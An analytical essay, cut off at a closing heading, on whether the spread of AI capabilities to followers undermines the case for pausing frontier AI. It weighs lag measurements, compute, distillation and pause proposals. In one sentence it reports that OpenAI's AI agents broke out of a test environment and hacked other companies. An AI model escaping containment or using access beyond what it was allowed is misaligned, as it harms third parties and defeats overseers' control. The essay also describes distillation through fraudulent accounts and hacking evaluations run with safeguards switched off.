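# Whether the spread of AI capabilities undermines the case for a pause

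## What a pause would stop, and the objection from diffusion

A pause on AI development is a deliberate halt, or a marked slowdown, in building more capable AI systems. Supporters hope it would allow time for AI safety research, for laws and inspectors to be put in place, and for the rest of society to adjust. The idea became widely known in March 2023 through an open letter. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow down.

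A persistent objection to a pause concerns capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the developers who have it first to everyone else. Critics argue that if the leaders stop, their followers will catch up and pass them, leaving the world worse off than before the pause. Many of these critics agree that AI could be catastrophic, but they think a pause would make catastrophe more likely.

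### Training, weights and inference

A frontier model is an AI model with general capability at or near the highest reached so far. Developers train it using a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025 with roughly 120 billion weights, was never the most capable model of its day, but its figures are public. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that its training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, sustains perhaps 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its rated speed. The training run therefore needs about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,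 which is more than 300 years on one chip or just under twelve days on 10,000. Training at this scale requires a data center, which a government can find.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. A single H100 has enough memory to run gpt-oss-120B. The model is also open-weight, meaning that OpenAI published its weights, so anyone with a suitable chip can download and run it. A later ban on training would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

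Algorithmic progress, the discovery of better methods, also lets the same amount of compute produce more capability each year. Analysts track this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does the work that 3 × 10²⁴ did before. A legal limit in FLOP caps training compute, but effective compute can still grow as methods improve.

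### Four proposals under one name

After a 2023 debate about an AI pause, the policy researcher David Manheim concluded that many opponents had been arguing against something supporters were not proposing. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), which summarizes the debate, also reports that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. At least four different proposals are called a pause.

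The smallest kind of pause is a company pause, in which one developer stops or holds back by itself. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), distinguishes two versions. A company can "burn a lead", slowing down only as far as its head start allows, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Short company pauses do happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

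In a national slowdown, one country or an alliance restrains all the developers under its laws. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is comparatively optimistic about this step because national governments already exist and regulate dangerous industries. But their laws don't reach foreign rivals. A company pause and a national slowdown are both unilateral, since each leaves at least one developer able to build frontier models unrestrained.

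A worldwide frontier-only pause forbids training runs above some compute threshold in every country and allows smaller work to continue. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, comes closest to this type. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but said this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, later wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that training compute is a good proxy for a model's power, so regulators could apply a pause to runs above a set amount.

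The most far-reaching proposal is a worldwide halt that also limits research. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement for such a halt, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise models could keep improving under the cap. They expect that the halt could last decades.

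### From six months to "pacing"

The Future of Life Institute's letter, dated March 22, 2023, called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months that included "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange the pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. The question of other countries catching up arose immediately, and the institute answered it in an FAQ nine days after the letter. It said that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control, and that six months is too short for others to catch up anyway. The second answer depends on the pause being brief, so it cannot be used to defend a longer one.

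In September 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity whose community takes a strong interest in AI risk, hosted a debate on pausing AI. According to Alexander, every participant thought AI was dangerous, but the organizers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so such a pause might not stop anything.

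The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. Belrose thought a binding worldwide treaty was unlikely to succeed, and dangerous if it did, because enforcing it would take some degree of global tyranny. Belrose therefore focused mainly on what would happen if only some countries paused. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily in AI to get ahead. The researchers least concerned with safety would take jobs at laboratories in those countries, perhaps working remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad. Each of these moves would shift work from more careful developers to less careful ones. As the countries outside the pause caught up, political pressure to lift it would also grow, and the pause would end in a hurry rather than gradually.

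Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. He pointed to the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and on human cloning. Belrose and Manheim disagreed partly about which pause was being proposed.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more ambitious proposal, a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at essentially every mental task) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

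The objection from diffusion has changed policy at Anthropic. Its earlier safety policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If the company cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it still promises to delay a highly capable model for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also says it might pause in other circumstances.

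By the summer, Anthropic was asking for the option of a pause that others would join. Its essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. But the company expects it would slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay adds that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less and would change who the front-runner is.

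"Pacing the Frontier", the letter from employees of AI companies, came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-out. It had 1,224 signatures at the start, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), which reproduces the text, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth without necessarily stopping it. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he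 had talked to did not want a pause.

The letter also concedes much of the objection by saying that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Four days earlier, a group of companies that eventually grew to 235 had published a letter defending open-weight models, which are among the main channels of diffusion. That letter also defends distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as Willison notes. OpenAI also signed the open-weights letter, so it now supports both the free release of models and preparations to slow frontier development. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI also urged the companies to coordinate the pace of frontier development, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

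### The objection step by step

Put in order, the argument from diffusion goes like this:

1. Followers are close behind the leaders.
2. When the leaders stop, the followers keep moving.
3. The followers who overtake are less careful than the leaders they replace.
4. Chips, money and methods pile up unused during the pause.
5. So the pause ends with worse developers in front and a sudden jump in capability.

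The first premise is about the lead, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and a follower matching it. Some advocates of a halt accept the premise. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They argue from this that China should be included in the pause, while a critic would cite the same estimate as a reason not to begin one.

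The argument needs Premise 2 as a separate premise, even though it sounds obvious, because a follower that depends on the leader's published methods, or on the outputs of the leader's models, might slow down when the leader does. A short lead protects nobody if the follower keeps its speed, but its shortness matters much less if the follower slows too.

If the third premise holds, a change of leader is a loss. In Alexander's version, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced pause holds back those companies in particular. Carlsmith uses illustrative numbers for the choice facing two rival countries. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does. If you are sure the rival will rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if the risk falls to 10% when both hold back,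 rushing against a patient rival adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a country that fears extinction would rather wait. The case for racing therefore depends on the second premise as well as the third.

Premise 4, the overhang argument, doesn't depend on rivals. Even if every developer stopped on the same day, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better methods. The forum post *We're not ready* warns that if a temporary ban on large training runs left algorithms and hardware free to improve, progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban lapsed.

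The conclusion in step 5 thus joins two separate arguments. The first three premises lead to worse developers in front, and the fourth leads to the jump. Belrose's deadline ties them together, since pressure from advancing rivals is one reason a pause might end all at once. Each premise also bears differently on the four proposals:

| Step | One company stops | One country or alliance slows | Worldwide ban on the largest runs | Worldwide halt that also limits research |
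|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Followers are close | Applies, to rivals at home and abroad | Applies, to foreign developers | Applies to states outside the ban and to cheats; others can lawfully rise as far as the limit | Applies only to states outside the halt and to cheats |
| 2. Followers keep moving | Applies | Applies abroad | Applies below the limit, where better methods still add capability | Applies only to outsiders and cheats |
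| 3. Overtakers are less careful | Applies | Applies | Applies to outsiders and cheats, and to small developers if better methods carry them past the old frontier | Applies only to outsiders and cheats |
| 4. Chips and methods pile up | Applies weakly, since rivals go on using both | Applies at home, less so abroad | Applies in full | Applies to chips if factories keep producing, much less to methods |
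| 5. Worse leaders and a jump | Mainly worse leaders | Both | Mainly the jump | The jump if the halt ends suddenly; worse leaders if enforcement fails |

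## How far behind the followers are

In 2026, estimates of the lag ran from about five weeks to ten months. They differ partly because some analysts compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights and sell access, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. Analysts also use different tests. On most broad measures, the best followers are three to eight months behind the best public models. If they kept up their pace, they would catch up during a pause of a year or more.

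### Measuring a lag in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with answers that a program or a person can score. No single benchmark covers general capability, so analysts combine many of them into an index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each benchmark in its Intelligence Index a chosen weight. The research group Epoch AI fits a statistical model instead, using the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each AI model *m* gets a capability C_m, each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and the expected score is:

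score of *m* on *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Fitting the formula to all the known scores together gives one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On Epoch AI's scale, the first GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

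An index lets us measure the lag as the time between two models' release dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on November 4, 2026. The first public closed model to score at least as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, whereas the Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.

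By December 3 no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release reduces it, so a figure taken on release day measures it at its shortest. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the daily lag over a period.

Both methods are backward-looking. Anyone weighing a pause needs to know how long followers will take to reach the leader's current level. The blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It can differ a good deal from the backward-looking lag. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed its score by November 4. Open models therefore took up to 148 days to match Fable 5, even though the backward-looking lag on November 4 was only 64 days.

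### Open models against closed ones

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This estimate is generous to open models because Epoch AI counted one as level with an earlier closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about as much as OpenAI gained in the more than eight months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

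Raschka's release-day figures are mostly shorter:

- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024): 71 days
- DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek (January 2025): 130 days
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026): 95 days
- Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026): 64 days
- Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model (December 2026): 175 days

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that the followers are close. In October it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

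Whether the lag has shrunk since 2024 depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) reports that on the Intelligence Index it fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* fitted a straight line to the same index and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate Artificial Analysis benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's figure for December 3, on the Progress Index, was 93 days.

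Other measurements show no narrowing either. Epoch AI put the lag at four months for early 2026, slightly longer than the three-month average it found in October 2025 for the period since January 2023. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the smallest gap around January 2025, within weeks of when yaroslavvb's chart shows it near its widest. Because the measurements disagree this much, the safest conclusion is that the lag has stayed at several months, with no reliable trend toward zero.

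### China against the United States

The two comparisons overlap, because Chinese companies released most of the strongest open models of 2026. But Amazon's Ergo is American and open, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps some of its Qwen models closed.

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

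In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's method is similar to Epoch AI's but uses individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The chance that a model with capability θ succeeds at a task with difficulty δ is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

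DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, but DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. CAISI's suite included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen. CAISI, an American agency, committed to its suite before it had results, which makes it less likely that it picked tests to favor American models. The forum post also found a larger lag on private benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on those and four to six months behind on public ones.

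Researchers call a test saturated when models all score too close to the top for it to tell them apart. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much saturation matters. GLM-5.2 is an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The table compares its percentage scores with those of Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
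|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced high school mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |

An index built from the first two rows would make the models look equal, but in the last two rows one model scores about twice as high as the other or more. Across its whole suite, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A percentage gap between scores can therefore mislead. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) described American and Chinese models as near parity, citing a 2.7% gap in Stanford University's annual AI Index. That figure doesn't measure how long Chinese developers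 would need to catch up. Saturation also distorts comparisons over time, since a test that separated the best models in 2023 may no longer do so in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this by splitting history into eras, each with its own benchmarks.

The choice of index mattered most when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, said that Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model had seemingly cut the American lead to weeks. In October 2022, some experts had put the lead at three years or more. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong. On FrontierMath,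 a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Government testers found a wide gap in hacking ability too. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so with an average of 20 flaws. For these tests, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards. Ordinary customers can't do that, so they would see a smaller gap.

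Still, the lag in hacking may have shortened. UK AISI put open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models at hacking, so a model can trail the frontier by half a year and still be capable enough to concern its developer.

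Projections give a longer gap. Using the ECI trend of Chinese models, scaling01 projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have beaten both forecasts. Seven months after the announcement, it passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. But the Progress Index is the type of index more favorable to Moonshot's models.

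### Models the public has not seen

All these figures count from the date a company releases or announces a model, but the company has usually been using it for some time by then. Anthropic's documentation, cited by scaling01, shows that its employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 105 days after employees got access. The February version may have been weaker, so nobody outside the company can be sure that employees had the same capabilities that much earlier.

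Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after Fable 5, but 253 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was as strong as Fable 5, the followers were more than eight months behind, while the public dates suggest less than five. scaling01 suspects that part of China's apparent catch-up in July came from American companies holding back their strongest models.

Followers also hold models back. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, twelve days before it released the weights. Counting from the announcement shortens Raschka's lag from 64 days to 52. Moonshot must have had the model earlier still, but there is no Chinese counterpart to the February date. The gap between the best internal models on each side is therefore unknown and could be longer or shorter than the public one.

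A company that pauses training still has its unreleased models, so its lead over rivals is the gap between its best model and theirs, released or not.

### From a data center to a home computer

Once a company releases a model's weights, how soon other people can use it depends on its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. The weights therefore fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 35 of them, and more in practice because running the model also takes working memory. A university or a medium-sized company can rent that many chips. Anyone who can do so trails the frontier only by the open-weight lag, which is about three months on Raschka's figures.

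Models that fit on one H100 GPU take longer to catch up with the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which fits on one, scored 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it came out in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the first frontier model at that level was OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, nearly eight months earlier.

Home computers are further behind still. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, falls within the same range. It has 35 billion weights, which at four bits each take up about 18 of the 32 gigabytes on such a card. Its ECI score of 145 matches the frontier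 of March or April 2025, ten or eleven months earlier, although the margin of error runs from 141 to 151.

An ability that exists only in the largest data centers today could be available on rented clusters within a few months and on some home computers within about a year. A pause on training would only stop the leaders from adding new abilities, while the existing ones would continue to spread to less powerful hardware.

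### The same lag at a faster pace

A four-month lag is a larger gap in capability when models improve quickly. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without this ability gained 6. A four-month lag is a gap of nearly 5 points at the faster rate and 2 points at the slower one.

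The research organization METR measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla also found that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. When a closed model can manage a 12-hour task, an open one can manage a task of about 7 hours.

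If progress sped up while the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the capability gap would widen, but an analyst who tracked only the months would miss the change. If closed models doubled every 3.9 months, the ratio would be 2.2 and the open model would manage five and a half hours. If they doubled every two months, the ratio would be 4.6 and the open model would manage only 2.6 hours.

The lag also changes when open and closed models improve at different speeds. Mozilla found that open models double their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. At Mozilla's rates, closed models need nearly 17 months to make the progress that open models make in a year, so the lag would shrink by almost five months a year and disappear within eleven months. On Raschka's measure, the release-day lag of Moonshot's models also fell, from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But two releases from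 one company are weak evidence of a trend, and Dborin's straight-line trend also reached zero, on a day when Raschka still measured a lag of three months.

Suppose the closed developers paused while ahead by Mozilla's ratio of 1.74, a distance that had taken closed models about 4.4 months to cover. By the same rough arithmetic, open models, at their faster rate, would draw level in about 3.1 months. This assumes that the open developers could keep doubling every 3.9 months with nobody ahead of them to learn from.

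## Whether followers could keep advancing if the leaders stopped

The 3.1-month estimate holds only if followers can keep up their pace with nobody ahead of them. They have their own chips and researchers, but they also use methods the leaders pioneered, staff the leaders trained, other developers' open weights and the outputs of the leaders' products. A halt at the frontier would cut off some, but not all, of this help. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese companies, which are the closest followers not subject to American law.

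### Their own chips and research

Followers have much less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). US export controls bar the sale of the best chips to China, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't make enough chips to replace them.

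*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment, which shows roughly how much power the chips can draw, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips the buildings hold. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

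Still, the chip shortage slows Chinese developers without stopping them. If 81,000 H100s each sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they could repeat the whole training run of gpt-oss-120B in about a day and a half, and do more than 60 times as much training in 90 days. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but notes that they can train on domestic ones at extra cost.

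The shortage is unlikely to end soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of compute is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

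Chinese developers therefore rely heavily on Nvidia chips that reach them by other routes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is over five times the power capacity of Horinger's four AI buildings. Some companies also rent chips in overseas data centers.

Having few chips has also pushed these companies to use them better. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot reports in its announcement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, that Kimi K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. DeepSeek invented a way to cut the memory a model needs while running, and a way to train models by trial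 and error with less compute.

But researchers need chips to find new methods as well as to use them. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI. Many of the biggest recent advances came from companies with plenty of compute. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed modern language models and reasoning models. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs, so they help the leaders most.

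### Methods, staff and models from others

Followers can copy a method once a leader has shown it works. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once somebody has done it, others know it is possible and put in the effort. If a leader stopped, it would no longer show followers what is possible, but they could still use everything it had already shown.

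Followers also learn from each other. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, links Chinese developers' openness to faster iteration among them. The AI researcher Gavin Leech traces some of Kimi K3's techniques to DeepSeek and to Alibaba's Qwen team. These exchanges would continue even if every American company stopped.

Other developers' open weights would remain available too. The American start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and followers can build on each other's models in the same way. This approach has limits, though. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's report warns that if open developers keep refining models of about a trillion weights, their models will converge with each other while the best closed models pull further ahead. Moonshot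 responded by building a model with 2.8 trillion weights, a step that Mowshowitz doubts it can repeat soon.

Hiring currently favors the leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But Belrose predicted that if the leaders halted, researchers who wanted to keep building more capable models might leave for countries where they still could.

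### Distillation

Followers can also learn directly from the leaders' products through distillation. It usually works like this:

1. The follower writes a large number of prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as repairing a faulty program.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, with written-out reasoning where possible.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running the repaired programs to see if they work.
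4. It trains its own model, called the student, to produce the remaining answers.

The follower can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, and then train the student to produce attempts that get high grades.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within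 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for the four companies.

According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, far more than the 4 billion or so needed to distill DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

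In July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement opposing such a ban. It called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Instead of a ban, it asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

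Anthropic also argues in the statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but cannot help them match or pass it. It reasons that distillation gives a developer a better model than its chips would normally allow, but that building a more powerful model than the leader's takes more compute than China has. Anthropic has a stake in this argument, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls, which look more effective if Chinese successes depend on copying.

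Distillation supports part of this claim, because a student can copy only what its teacher can already do and usually loses some of that ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while the largest of the smaller models distilled from it scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%. However, a developer can then train the student by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and the teacher's ability doesn't limit how far the student can improve at that stage.

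### How much of their progress is borrowed

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes the strongest claim that followers depend on the leaders. It notes that since early 2025 the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months, and argues that a repeating cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent innovation does. But a steady ratio of compute between the two countries would also produce a steady lag, and Epoch AI leans toward that explanation. SCSP adds that benchmark scores cannot distinguish China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

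The dispute intensified when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. One user found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Another user suggested that distillation could explain why the model was relatively weak at hacking, since Fable 5 refuses hacking tasks and would have given Moonshot few examples to copy.

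However, Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. A full training run might take three months, so Fable 5 probably influenced only the final stages, although Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models before that. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution. Mowshowitz thinks distillation is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

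Leech tried to put numbers on it. The estimate, which Mowshowitz reproduces, covers only what Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3's "outsized benchmark gains", and not everything the model can do:

| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning the model to benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning it to common uses, and shallow generalization | 20% |
| Cheating, and exploiting flaws in how tests are scored | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
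| Innovation that Western frontier models did not already have | 10% |
| Deeper gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

By this estimate, most of the gains come from doing well on tests and familiar tasks. Excluding the top three rows, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 percentage points, or about 43%.

*America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, uses Leech's estimate to argue that slowing American developers might also slow open models elsewhere, without any treaty. But it calls this argument speculation without much empirical grounding, and says it is unclear how confident Leech is in the numbers. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models.

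### A toy model of catching up

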